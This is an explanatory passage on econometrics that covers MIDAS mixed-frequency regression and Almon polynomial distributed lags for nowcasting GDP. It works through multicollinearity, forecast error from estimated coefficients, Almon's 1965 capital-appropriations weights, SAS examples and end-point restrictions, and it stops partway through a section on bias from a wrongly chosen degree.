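# MIDAS regression and Almon lag polynomials for nowcasting with mixed-frequency data

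## Nowcasting with data of different frequencies, and why long lags are collinear

MIDAS (mixed-data sampling) regression predicts a variable that appears rarely, such as quarterly GDP growth, from variables that appear more often, such as monthly surveys or daily share prices. It was first used in finance. Macroeconomists now use it mainly for nowcasting, which means estimating a variable's value for the current or just-ended period before the official figure exists. A MIDAS regression may include dozens of past values of the same series, and these closely resemble one another. Most versions of the method therefore constrain the weights on those values to follow a smooth curve. The economist Shirley Almon proposed using a polynomial to do this in 1965, before MIDAS existed.

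Nowcasts of GDP are needed because official figures come out weeks after the quarter ends and may then be revised. The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, did not publish its first estimate of US growth until 29 October. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026) put annualised growth at 3.4%. Four weeks later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026) raised the figure to 4.3%. The BEA's *Release Schedule* lists the first fourth-quarter estimate for 28 January 2027.

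Central banks cannot wait that long, and monthly data arrive in the meantime. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses them to update its estimate of GDP growth six or seven times a month. On 1 December 2026, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) put fourth-quarter growth at 3.1%, eight weeks before the official number. According to EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026), the estimate for that quarter had moved between 2.9% and 3.7% since late October, and the model's last nowcast for the third quarter was 3.3%. That was a tenth of a point below the first official figure and one point below the revised one, so anyone evaluating a nowcast has to choose which version of GDP to compare it with. One good quarter is also weak evidence that the model is accurate, and the Atlanta Fed warns that the error can still be substantial just before the release.

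### Three ways to use a monthly indicator

When a forecaster uses a monthly indicator to nowcast quarterly GDP growth, the indicator is the predictor and GDP growth is the target. The frequency ratio, $m$, is the number of predictor observations in one target period. For a quarterly target, it is 3 with monthly data and about 60 with data for each trading day. The two series do not line up row by row, so the forecaster has to decide what to do with the extra observations.

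The usual approach is to average the three months and run an ordinary quarterly regression. Foroni and Marcellino (2013), in *A Survey of Econometric Methods for Mixed-Frequency Data*, also describe summing the months when the series is a flow, or keeping only the latest month, on the view that it already reflects the earlier ones. Forecasters can also interpolate the quarterly series to a monthly one, but they rarely do. In the middle of a quarter, some months are still missing. With a "bridge equation", a small monthly model forecasts the missing months, and the completed quarterly average then goes into the regression for GDP. GDPNow works on this principle, forecasting 13 components of GDP separately and then adding them up.

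Averaging looks like a neutral preparation of the data, but it is a strong assumption about weights. To see this, write the regression with every month visible:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_0 x_t + \beta_1 x_{t-1/m} + \beta_2 x_{t-2/m} + \dots + \beta_{K-1} x_{t-(K-1)/m} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the target in quarter $t$, $x_t$ is the predictor in the last month of that quarter, $x_{t-1/m}$ is its value one month earlier, and $\varepsilon_t$ is an error with variance $\sigma^2$. Econometricians call such an equation a distributed lag because it spreads the predictor's effect over several dates, each with its own lag weight $\beta_j$. A regression on the quarterly average is the same equation with $\beta_0 = \beta_1 = \beta_2$ and zero weight on earlier months. Keeping only the last month sets every weight but $\beta_0$ to zero. In *The MIDAS Touch*, Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004)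 object to averaging because it imposes restrictions that nobody has examined and throws away information.

At the other extreme, the forecaster can leave all $K$ weights free and estimate them by ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimizes the sum of squared errors. OLS needs no numerical search. If $X$ is the table of predictor values, with one row per quarter and one column per lag, the solution is $(X'X)^{-1}X'y$.

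An unrestricted regression is feasible with monthly data, since a year of lags takes only 12 coefficients. Daily data require many more. Ghysels and colleagues calculate that, at 22 trading days a month, six months of daily observations need 6 × 22 = 132 coefficients, and a year needs about 264. Twenty-five years of quarterly GDP supply only 100 observations. OLS has no unique solution when the coefficients outnumber the observations, so it cannot uniquely estimate the unrestricted regression with even six months of daily lags.

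The compromise is to keep all the lags but make their weights follow a curve, $\beta_j = f(j;\theta)$, where $\theta$ contains two or three parameters whether there are 12 lags or 132. The curve can decline, rise or have a hump, depending on the $\theta$ estimated from the data. Whether this improves on free coefficients depends on how much error they introduce and how much a wrong curve would introduce. Both can be calculated fairly exactly, but the answers differ depending on whether the forecaster wants to know the weights or only wants the forecast.

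### What twelve lags of a persistent series can reveal

Monthly indicators differ in how closely one month resembles the next. The ISM index, a survey of US manufacturers, fell by 0.1 point to 55.4 in November 2026 (dpa-AFX, *USA: ISM-Industriestimmung kaum verändert auf hohem Niveau*, 2026). Industrial production fell by 0.4% in October after rising by 0.7% in September (Times of Oman, *US industrial production declines 0.4 pc in October*, 2026). Two months are too few to establish a correlation, but the contrast is familiar, since survey indices tend to change more gradually than monthly growth rates.

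Suppose that values of a drifting series $d$ months apart have correlation $0.9^d$, which is 0.9 for neighbouring months, 0.81 at two months and 0.31 at eleven. If the regression includes 12 lags of this series, the columns of $X$ are strongly correlated with one another, which is called multicollinearity. OLS then has to separate the effect of March from the effect of April using quarters in which the two months had nearly the same values.

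For any one coefficient, the variance of the OLS estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T \operatorname{Var}(x)} \cdot \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of quarters and $R_j^2$ is the share of lag $j$'s variance that the other lags explain. Only the unexplained remainder is of any use in estimating $\beta_j$. With the correlation pattern $\rho^d$, the two neighbours of a lag carry everything that the other lags know about it. They leave a fraction $(1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$ unexplained, which is 0.19/1.81, or about a tenth, when $\rho$ is 0.9. A lag at either end has just one neighbour, which leaves $1-\rho^2 = 0.19$. In units of $\sigma^2/(T\operatorname{Var}(x))$, the variance of an interior coefficient is therefore

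$$\frac{1+0.81}{1-0.81} = 9.53$$

and that of an end coefficient is $1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$. With uncorrelated lags every one of these would be 1.

The sum of the 12 coefficients is estimated much more precisely than any one of them. It measures the total effect, meaning the change in the target when the predictor rises by one unit and stays there for a year. The 12 variances add up to 105.8, but the estimation errors of neighbouring coefficients are negatively correlated (about −0.5), because a regression that overestimates March's coefficient tends to underestimate April's. The covariances contribute −104.2, so the variance of the sum is only 1.58. With uncorrelated lags it would be 12.

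| Correlation of adjacent months | Interior coefficient | End coefficient | Sum of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 6.92 |
| 0.9 | 9.53 | 5.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 1.06 |

So persistence does not destroy information across the board. It moves information away from the timing of the effect and towards its total. Suppose that the error and the predictor both have variance 1, that $T$ is 100, and that the true total effect is 1, spread evenly, so that each weight is 0.083. The standard error of an interior weight is 0.31, nearly four times the weight itself. The standard error of the total is 0.13. A researcher who plots the 12 estimates will see a jagged line that crosses zero several times, and will also be able to say with great confidence that the total effect is positive. (These are large-sample figures. At $T = 100$ the variances run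 about 15% higher.)

Foroni and Marcellino say that distributed-lag researchers adopted Almon's curves to reduce multicollinearity, which is a good reason for anyone who wants to know the shape of the response. Policymakers want to know if the effect of a tax cut peaks after two quarters, and unrestricted lag coefficients on a persistent series will not show it. A curve supplies the missing information by assuming a shape for those coefficients. It is less obvious that forecasters have the same problem.

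### The forecast cost of a coefficient

A nowcast is the sum of the predictor's latest values, each multiplied by its estimated weight, so errors in the weights matter only through their effect on that sum. Suppose OLS sets one interior weight 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low. The forecast is then off by 0.3 times the difference between two adjacent months. For a predictor with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 between adjacent months, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the typical forecast error is 0.13. If both weights were 0.3 too high, it would be 0.58. Collinearity makes the offsetting errors large, while errors in the same direction, which affect the forecast more, stay small.

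When the rows of $X$ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the two effects cancel exactly. On average, estimation error adds

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{K}{T-K-1}$$

to the expected squared forecast error, whatever the correlations among the lags. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, states the formula, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, a paper about training decision models that starts from plain least squares, prove it in three lines. Given $X$, the errors in the coefficients have covariance $\sigma^2(X'X)^{-1}$. Averaged over Gaussian samples, $(X'X)^{-1}$ equals $\Sigma^{-1}/(T-K-1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the lags. The forecast for a new quarter weights these errors by $\Sigma$ again. The product $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, the sum of its diagonal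 is $K$, and the correlations have dropped out.

Mourtada points out that OLS fits the same equation and produces the same forecast if the 12 lags are replaced by any 12 linearly independent combinations of them, such as the latest month and the 11 month-to-month changes. One can always choose combinations that are uncorrelated, which removes the collinearity without changing the forecast.

Estimating many coefficients makes a forecast less accurate. With 100 quarters of data, three coefficients raise the expected squared error by 3% of the error variance, 12 raise it by 14%, and 60 raise it by 154%. A regression needs only one quarter of daily lags on a single predictor, or a year of monthly lags on five, to reach about 60 coefficients.

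A formula in *Cross-validation* (2021) separates the steep rise into two parts. Even if the new quarter repeated a combination of lags already in the sample, estimation error would add $K/T$ on average, or 12% for 12 coefficients and 60% for 60. The rest arises because the new quarter brings a new combination, which adds 2 percentage points at $K = 12$ but 94 at $K = 60$, where the sample has too few quarters to cover all the directions in which the lags can vary.

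A simple benchmark for an OLS regression is a forecast that always equals the average of past growth. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, calculates the share of the target's variance that the predictors must truly explain before OLS can be expected to match this benchmark. With 100 observations and the most favourable layout of the data, that share is 5% for three predictors, 14% for 12 and 61% for 60. Few single indicators explain 61% of the variance in quarterly GDP growth. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, similarly found that the number of regressors that minimises squared prediction error is a small fraction of the number of data points.

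In general, a different estimator cannot avoid this estimation error while leaving the weights free. Mourtada proves that OLS is minimax in this setting, meaning that no other method has a smaller worst-case error when the true coefficients could be anything. Improving on OLS therefore requires some knowledge of the coefficients. Assuming that lag weights vary smoothly can help to the extent that the assumption is true.

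### When a restriction pays

Sudjianto and Burakov make this bargain exact. Suppose a restriction replaces the $K$ lags by $r$ fixed combinations of them, as averaging does, and as any curve does if it is linear in its parameters. Let $B$ be the variance of the part of the true signal that these combinations miss. Then the restricted regression forecasts better than the free one if and only if

$$B < \sigma^2\,\frac{K-r}{T-K-1}$$

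With 12 lags and 100 quarters of data, a three-parameter curve can miss signal worth up to 10% of the error variance and still beat freely estimated weights. With 60 lags it can miss up to 146%, so almost any reasonable curve will beat them. This tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 12 lags, a curve that misses signal worth 5% of the error variance beats free weights until the sample reaches 193 quarters, or about 48 years, and does worse after that.

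Collinearity also reduces the harm done by a wrong restriction on the weights. Suppose only the last month of the quarter affects GDP, but the forecaster averages all three. If the months were uncorrelated, the average would miss 67% of the variance of the signal. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring months, it misses only 11%, because the other two months are good proxies for the last one. The same correlation makes the wrong weights hard to detect.

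At $T = 100$, estimating three free weights adds so little estimation error that averaging the months is better only if the variance it misses is no more than 2% of the error variance. In the example, this means the last month must explain less than about 16% of the variance of GDP growth. There is therefore little reason to restrict the weights when using one quarter of monthly data on a strong indicator. The argument for fitting the weights to a curve is stronger when there are more lags and predictors.

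### Where the formula breaks down

Two of the assumptions behind $K/(T-K-1)$ are doubtful for macroeconomic data. One is that the rows are independent, but with 12 monthly lags and a quarterly target, each row shares nine of its 12 months with the row before. The percentages above are therefore only a rough guide to size.

The Gaussian assumption is optimistic too. Mourtada shows that for any distribution of the predictors, the error added by estimation is at least $K/(T-K+1)$, which is 13.5% for 12 lags and 100 quarters, so the Gaussian figure of 13.8% is close to the best case. Other distributions can do far worse because of leverage, a measure of how strongly a single observation pulls the fitted equation towards itself. If a few extreme quarters have most of the leverage, the estimates depend on those quarters alone.

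Tipton quantifies this for 100 observations and 10 predictors, using an efficiency factor that equals 1 when leverage is perfectly even. The factor is 0.979 for collinear Gaussian predictors, so collinearity alone barely lowers it. It falls to 0.749 for skewed predictors and to 0.549 for predictors that are both skewed and collinear. In that last case, the error added by estimation rises from about 12% of the error variance to 23%. In simulations, Sudjianto and Burakov also find that the Gaussian formula understates this added error when predictors are heavy-tailed and samples are small. Macroeconomic predictors have such tails because of recessions and financial crises.

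Collinearity does its real damage to forecasts when the pattern among the lags changes after estimation. The cancellation described above needs the new quarter's lags to move together as they did in the sample. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix during estimation and $\Sigma_f$ the one at the time of the forecast, the proof in Sudjianto and Burakov goes through with $\Sigma_f$ in the second place, and the cost becomes

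$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_f)}{T-K-1}$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. In the 12-lag example with 100 quarters, the cost is 14% as long as neighbouring months keep their correlation of 0.9. If the correlation falls to 0.8 while the variance stays the same, the cost nearly doubles, to 26%. At 0.5 it is 62%, and if the months become uncorrelated it is 122%. (A rise to 0.95 would lower it to 8%.) A strike or a lockdown that hits one month and spares its neighbours is a small-scale version of this. The forecast then depends on the difference between two adjacent weights, which the sample had left almost undetermined.

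A regression on the simple 12-month average has almost no estimation error of this kind, because the sample determines its one coefficient well. But wrong weights do more harm once the months stop moving together, because collinearity no longer limits the error they cause. In the example where only the last month matters and the forecaster averages three, the share of the signal's variance that is missed rises from 11% back to 67%. A forecaster who expects such breaks has reason to want few parameters, and more reason to care whether the weight curve has the right shape.

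## 1965: Almon puts the lag weights on a polynomial

Shirley Almon (1935–1975) was an American economist who worked at the National Bureau of Economic Research and in the Federal Reserve System before earning a doctorate at Harvard in 1964. Doctors diagnosed her with a brain tumour in 1967, and she died at 40. In a short account of her life, the econometrician David Giles (2016) counts only two academic papers. The Almon lag takes its name from the first, "The Distributed Lag Between Capital Appropriations and Expenditures", published in Econometrica in 1965 (volume 33, issue 1).

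An appropriation is a company's approval of money for new plant and equipment. The spending follows over several quarters, as the company orders machines and puts up buildings, so appropriations help to predict investment. Almon wanted to know how the spending is spread out. Her data came from the National Industrial Conference Board, which surveyed the 1,000 largest US manufacturers every quarter. Hamilton, in *Estimating Lengths and Orders of Delays in System Dynamics Models*, reprints her estimates for 1953 to 1961. The weight on appropriations is 0.048 in the quarter of approval, rises to 0.167 four quarters later and falls back to 0.053 after seven. The eight weights add up to 0.924, so companies spent about 92 cents of each dollar they had approved, and Hamilton notes that cancelled projects account for nearly all of the rest. The average delay was 3.55 quarters. (Hamilton's text has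 "years", but the data are quarterly.)

Economists had put lag weights on curves before, but those curves were less flexible. Irving Fisher's 1937 weights followed a straight line, according to Poirier's *Spline Lags* (1975), and Leendert Koyck's 1954 weights shrank by a constant ratio from one lag to the next. Koyck's curve always gives the latest period the largest weight, which doesn't suit building projects. Solow's *On a Family of Lag Distributions* (1960) extended it to a family that includes hump-shaped curves, but Hamilton advises against these because they are very difficult to estimate.

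### From twelve weights to three parameters

Almon treated the weight as a function of the lag number. If the function is a quadratic, then

$$\beta_j = \theta_0 + \theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

and three parameters determine every weight. With 12 lags, the 12 equations fit into one matrix equation, $\beta = P\theta$, where row $j$ of $P$ contains the powers of $j$:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots \\ 1 & 11 & 121 \end{pmatrix}$$

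Substituting $P\theta$ for $\beta$ in the distributed-lag regression gives

$$y = \alpha + X\beta + \varepsilon = \alpha + (XP)\theta + \varepsilon$$

The table $X$ has 12 columns, one for each lag, and $XP$ has three. Almon's data had the same frequency on both sides ($m = 1$), so these columns are

$$z_{0t} = \sum_j x_{t-j}, \qquad z_{1t} = \sum_j j\,x_{t-j}, \qquad z_{2t} = \sum_j j^2 x_{t-j}$$

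With monthly lags and a quarterly target, the only change is that the subscript $t-j$ becomes $t-j/3$.

Everything in $P$ is a known number, so a forecaster can compute the three new regressors before estimating anything. The unknown $\theta$ enters linearly, and OLS finds it by formula. If $y$ and the lags are measured from their means, which takes care of the intercept,

$$\hat\theta = (P'X'XP)^{-1}P'X'y$$

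The last step goes back from the parameters to the weights:

$$\hat\beta = P\hat\theta, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) = P\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\,P'$$

The variance formula involves no approximation, because each weight is a fixed linear combination of the three estimates. (The exponential Almon lag of the MIDAS literature is a different function, in which the parameters sit inside an exponential, and it needs nonlinear least squares.)

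Avoiding a numerical search mattered a lot at the time. In the late 1960s, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used Almon lags to compare the effects of monetary and fiscal policy. Even for these regressions, the bank had to borrow computing power from the aircraft maker McDonnell-Douglas, according to a message from the economist Michael Belongia that Giles posted.

One can also leave the 12 coefficients in the regression and restrict them directly. The third differences of a quadratic are zero, so for every $j$ from 3 to 11

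$$\beta_j - 3\beta_{j-1} + 3\beta_{j-2} - \beta_{j-3} = 0$$

That makes nine restrictions on 12 coefficients, which again leaves three free. In *From the help desk*, McDowell (2004) ran both versions on simulated data, with 13 weights on a fourth-degree polynomial. The weights and standard errors matched to every printed digit.

Giles (2017), in *Explaining the Almon Distributed Lag Model*, traces the use of a polynomial to Weierstrass's theorem that a polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes. The degree may have to be high, however. A polynomial of degree 11 passes through any 12 weights exactly, so estimating it is the same as estimating the weights freely. All the gain comes from keeping the degree low, usually between 2 and 4. A low degree is an assumption about the weights, and their estimates are biased if it is wrong.

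### The appropriations data, fitted with a quadratic

The software company SAS uses a later version of Almon's data to demonstrate the method. SAS's *Example 15.1* fits a quadratic to the current quarter and five lags, using 60 quarters of data labelled 1952 to 1967. The table sets its weights beside Almon's, with standard errors in brackets. (Those for Almon follow from the t ratios that Hamilton prints.)

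| Lag in quarters | Almon, 1953–61 | SAS, 1952–67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 (0.023) | 0.089 (0.036) |
| 1 | 0.099 (0.016) | 0.104 (0.011) |
| 2 | 0.141 (0.013) | 0.127 (0.025) |
| 3 | 0.165 (0.023) | 0.158 (0.025) |
| 4 | 0.167 (0.023) | 0.197 (0.011) |
| 5 | 0.146 (0.013) | 0.244 (0.037) |
| 6 | 0.105 (0.016) | not included |
| 7 | 0.053 (0.024) | not included |
| Sum | 0.924 | 0.921 |

The last quarter in the SAS listing is a convenient one for following the arithmetic. Appropriations were 5,465 million dollars in that quarter and, going backwards, 5,550, 5,465, 5,412, 5,707 and 5,785 million in the five before it. Their sum is $z_0$ = 33,384. Multiplying each figure by its lag number before adding gives $z_1$ = 84,469, and multiplying by the square of the lag number gives $z_2$ = 312,055. The six SAS weights correspond to $\hat\theta$ = (0.08947, 0.01081, 0.004036). With the intercept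 of 210, the fitted value is

$$210 + 0.08947 \times 33{,}384 + 0.01081 \times 84{,}469 + 0.004036 \times 312{,}055 \approx 5{,}370$$

Multiplying the six appropriations by the six unrounded weights and adding the intercept gives the same 5,370 million. Companies actually spent 5,467 million. The error of about 100 million is normal for this equation, whose residuals have a standard deviation of 158 million.

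The two columns have almost the same total but differ in timing. Almon's weights peak at four quarters and then decline, while the SAS weights are still rising at five quarters, the last lag included. This is probably partly because the SAS equation leaves out the spending that comes after six and seven quarters. Almon's weights on those two lags add up to 0.158. At lags 4 and 5, the SAS weights exceed hers by a total of 0.129, as one would expect if these lags were closely correlated with the missing ones and had absorbed their effect. But the samples also differ, and so does the treatment of the ends of the curve, which affects the weights.

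Neither column should be read too literally. The Durbin-Watson statistic of the SAS fit is only 0.62, and it would be near 2 if errors were unrelated from one quarter to the next. The errors are therefore strongly persistent, and the standard errors are probably too small. SAS also tests the three restrictions that the quadratic puts on six free weights and rejects none (the p-values are 0.96, 0.68 and 0.58). But the lags are so collinear that many other curves would have passed too.

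### What a quadratic adds to the 12-lag example

Take again 12 monthly lags of a series whose neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9. In units of $\sigma^2/(T\operatorname{Var}(x))$, the variance of a freely estimated weight was 5.26 at either end and 9.53 in between. The covariance formula above gives the corresponding figures for a quadratic, on the condition that the true weights do lie on one. If $\Omega$ is the correlation matrix of the lags, they are the diagonal of

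$$P(P'\Omega P)^{-1}P'$$

The variance is now 0.55 at lags 0 and 11, 0.18 at lags 1 and 10, and 0.06 at lags 2, 3, 8 and 9. It rises again to 0.15 at the middle lags, where it is about 64 times smaller than before.

With 100 quarters of data, unit variances and a true weight of 0.083 on every lag, the standard error of a middle weight falls from 0.31 to 0.04. A researcher can now distinguish most of the weights from zero, rather than none of them. The two end weights remain uncertain, with standard errors of 0.07, because they have neighbouring lags on only one side.

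The quadratic hardly changes the variance of the sum of the weights, which falls from 1.58 to 1.56, because the data had already determined the total effect about as well as they could. It mainly adds information about timing, which comes from the assumption of smoothness. Similarly, in the appropriations example, two curves built on different assumptions produced the same total but different profiles.

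Estimating three parameters instead of 12 also helps forecasters by cutting the estimation error in the forecast from 14% of the error variance to 3%, whether or not the months are correlated.

### The new regressors are collinear too

Textbook accounts usually present the Almon lag as a cure for collinearity, and some say that the new regressors are free of it. Hamilton argues that multicollinearity should not be a problem because the regressors involve different powers of the lag number. Giles expects them to be far less collinear than the original lags. But the encyclopedia entry *Lags, Distributed* warns that the constructed regressors are themselves likely to be collinear and their coefficients insignificant.

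The encyclopedia's claim holds in the 12-lag example. The correlation is 0.96 between $z_0$ and $z_1$ and 0.99 between $z_1$ and $z_2$, compared with only 0.9 between neighbouring months of the original series. $z_1$ and $z_2$ are so highly correlated because their weights in $P$, $j$ and $j^2$, are both small for recent months and large for distant ones, so the two sums draw mainly on the same months.

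In such a regression, the t ratios on the polynomial coefficients can be small even when the regression fits well or the lag weights are precisely estimated. Humphreys (2002), in *Coding Almon Polynomial Lags in Econometrics Programs*, fits a quadratic over the current value and four lags of output to explain investment by US manufacturers. The regression accounts for 98.6% of the variance, yet the t ratios on $z_0$ and $z_1$ are 1.16 and −0.74. In McDowell's simulation, where the true weights decline smoothly from 0.8 to 0.05, the coefficients on the second, third and fourth powers have t ratios of 0.13, 0.36 and −0.53, but all except the last of the 13 lag weights computed from the polynomial have t ratios above 4.

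The coefficients on the powers are poorly determined individually, but their errors offset each other when the coefficients combine into a weight, just as errors in neighbouring lag weights offset each other in a forecast.

#### Lagrange interpolation and the direct method

Raw powers are only one way to write a polynomial, and Almon herself used another. A quadratic is fixed by its values at any three points, so one can take the weights at three chosen lags as the parameters and obtain the others by interpolation. Pollock, in *The Almon Lag*, gives the general formula, which goes back to Lagrange. For a polynomial of degree $q$ with chosen points $\tau_0, \dots, \tau_q$,

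$$\beta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{q} p_i\,\delta_i(j), \qquad \delta_i(j) = \prod_{l \neq i} \frac{j-\tau_l}{\tau_i-\tau_l}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight at lag $\tau_i$. The function $\delta_i$ equals 1 at $\tau_i$ and 0 at the other chosen points, so the curve goes through every $p_i$. Suppose the chosen lags are 0, 5 and 10. The weight at lag 3 is then

$$\beta_3 = 0.28\,p_0 + 0.84\,p_1 - 0.12\,p_2$$

and similar rows for the other lags make up a new matrix to use in place of $P$. The advantage is that the regression output is readable, because each coefficient is itself a lag weight. When McDowell re-estimated the simulated example in this form, the five coefficients were simply the weights at lags 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

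J. Phillip Cooper compared the two approaches in 1972 and called the version with raw powers the direct method. The direct method is simpler to program and has become the usual way to explain the Almon lag. McDowell reports that Cooper still preferred Almon's version for estimation because he thought its less regular columns made collinear regressors less likely.

That preference cannot affect the estimated weights. Any other way of writing the same polynomials replaces $P$ by $PJ$, where $J$ is an invertible matrix. The estimated weights become

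$$PJ\,(J'P'X'XPJ)^{-1}J'P'X'y = P\,(P'X'XP)^{-1}P'X'y$$

and $J$ has cancelled. The weights, their standard errors and the forecast are all the same. What can differ is rounding error inside the computer. With a fourth-degree polynomial over 60 daily lags, the last column of $P$ runs up to $59^4$, or 12 million, next to a column of ones, and a careless program may lose accuracy. In informal simulations McDowell found no benefit from Almon's version, and expects one only if the raw-power regressors are so collinear that the computer cannot solve the regression at all.

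#### Centred and orthogonal polynomials

Someone who still wants less collinear regressors can measure the lag number from the middle of the window, using $j - 5.5$ in place of $j$. In the 12-lag example, this removes the correlation of $z_1$ with the other two regressors, but $z_0$ and the squared term still have a correlation of 0.97 because both are sums with no negative multipliers.

Subtracting a constant from the squared term deals with most of this. The mean of $(j-5.5)^2$ over the 12 lags is 143/12, and the polynomials

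$$1, \qquad j - 5.5, \qquad (j-5.5)^2 - \tfrac{143}{12}$$

are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them sums to zero over the lags. The remaining correlation is −0.26. It is not zero because the columns of $P$ are orthogonal but the months in $X$ are still correlated with one another.

SAS builds its polynomials this way, using a recursion that its *Polynomial Distributed Lag Estimation* credits to Emerson (1968). *Polynomial Distributed Lag Estimation* recommends using the t ratio of the highest-degree term to test whether a lower degree would do. That t ratio is the same with raw powers, because changing the lower-order terms only rescales the coefficient of the highest one. The other t ratios depend on how the polynomial is written, which is why the low values for $z_0$ and $z_1$ in Humphreys's output mean little. In the appropriations example, the squared term has a t ratio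 of 0.42, so a straight line, the shape Fisher used in 1937, would have fitted nearly as well, though here it would slope upwards rather than downwards.

Centring and orthogonal polynomials therefore make the output tidier but do not change the estimates. The variance of a middle weight falls from 9.53 to 0.15 whether the regressors are correlated at 0.99 or −0.26, because the reduction comes entirely from estimating three parameters instead of 12.

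### Tying down the ends

A quadratic is least precise at the ends of the curve, where economists are also most likely to have an opinion. They may believe that the effect dies away by the end of the window, or that it does so gradually. An end-point restriction imposes such a belief as a constraint on the polynomial's coefficients.

Take a cubic,

$$f(j) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2 + \theta_3 j^3$$

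and require both its value and its slope to be zero at a far end $L$. The slope condition, $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 L + 3\theta_3 L^2 = 0$, gives

$$\theta_1 = -2L\theta_2 - 3L^2\theta_3$$

Putting this into the condition $f(L) = 0$ gives

$$\theta_0 = L^2\theta_2 + 2L^3\theta_3$$

Two of the four parameters are gone. Collecting the terms in $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ leaves

$$\beta_j = (L-j)^2\,\bigl[\theta_2 + \theta_3(2L + j)\bigr]$$

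The squared factor guarantees that the curve reaches zero at $L$ and is flat when it gets there. An equivalent and tidier form is $\beta_j = a(L-j)^2 + b(L-j)^3$, with two free parameters, $a$ and $b$. The regression needs only two constructed variables,

$$\sum_j (L-j)^2 x_{t-j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j (L-j)^3 x_{t-j}$$

and remains ordinary least squares. The same substitution works for any restriction that is linear in $\theta$. Giles, for instance, takes a quadratic and sets only its slope to zero at the last lag, $n$. Then $\theta_1 = -2n\theta_2$, and the regressors are $z_0$ and $z_2 - 2nz_1$.

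Users differ on where to put $L$. If it is the last lag in the window, the last weight is zero and the regression effectively has one fewer lag. Pollock places the zero one step beyond the window, so the last weight can be positive.

The table below applies the tied cubic to the 12-lag example, with $L = 11$. The figures are variances in units of $\sigma^2/(T\operatorname{Var}(x))$, and each column assumes its restrictions are true.

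| Lag | Free weights | Quadratic | Cubic tied at lag 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 9.53 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 9.53 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 9.53 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9.53 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 11 | 5.26 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Sum of all 12 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

The distant weights now look extremely precise, but only because the researcher's assumptions restrict them. The data don't affect the weight at lag 11 and barely affect the weight at lag 10. At lag 0, where the researcher has imposed nothing, the variance is slightly higher than under the quadratic. This is a drawback for nowcasting, where the most recent month often matters most.

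Giles warns that a false end-point restriction makes the estimates biased and inconsistent, so more data do not correct them. In the 12-lag example, suppose the true weight is 0.083 on every lag and a researcher fits the tied cubic. In a very large sample, the estimated weights would start at −0.01, peak at 0.15 at lag 4 and decline to zero at lag 11. A reader of the graph would conclude that the effect builds up over four months and then fades, when it is actually constant.

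The forecast would suffer much less. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring months, the wrongly restricted curve misses only 5% of the variance of the signal. At $T = 100$, with the same unit variances as before, missing that signal and estimating two parameters add about 6% to the error variance. The correct quadratic adds 3%, and free weights add 14%. The wrongly restricted curve therefore still forecasts better than free weights, though the quadratic with untied ends forecasts better than both.

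A less rigid option is to estimate where the curve ends. *Estimation of Polynomial Distributed Lags and Leads with End Point Constraints* (1992) fixes the degree, requires the polynomial to be zero at some lag and estimates that lag along with the other parameters. That lag need not be a whole number of periods. Because it enters the weights nonlinearly, the regression can no longer be estimated by plain OLS.

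Lagrange interpolation makes it especially easy to force the curve to zero at a given lag, which may be the best argument for the form Almon chose. If that lag is one of the interpolation points, its parameter is zero and its regressor drops out. Pollock does this at both ends, with zeros one period before the first lag and one period after the last.

Almon evidently did the same. To the third decimal, all eight of her weights satisfy

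$$\beta_j = (j+1)(8-j)\,(0.006 + 0.001252\,j - 0.000167\,j^2)$$

which is a fourth-degree polynomial with zeros at $j = -1$ and $j = 8$, and three free parameters. A curve that is positive between two zeros has to rise and then fall. Some of the famous hump in manufacturers' spending was therefore there before she looked at the data, which could decide how high it was and where it peaked. The SAS quadratic, with neither end tied, has no hump at all.

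## The 1970s: errors from the wrong degree or lag length

Almon and SAS obtained differently shaped weights for manufacturers' spending partly because they used different degrees, lag lengths and end-points. Researchers usually made these choices by trying several combinations, which Poirier called a "fishing expedition". During the 1970s, econometricians worked out how much error a wrong choice causes and whether researchers could detect it from the regression output.

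### Variance and squared bias

Suppose the true weights $\beta$ do not lie on the chosen polynomial. Averaged over many samples, the Almon estimate is then

$$E(\hat\beta) = P(P'X'XP)^{-1}P'X'X\beta$$

which equals $\beta$ only if some $\theta$ satisfies $\beta = P\theta$. Otherwise the estimate is biased. But restricted weights vary less from sample to sample than free ones, so their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, can still be lower.

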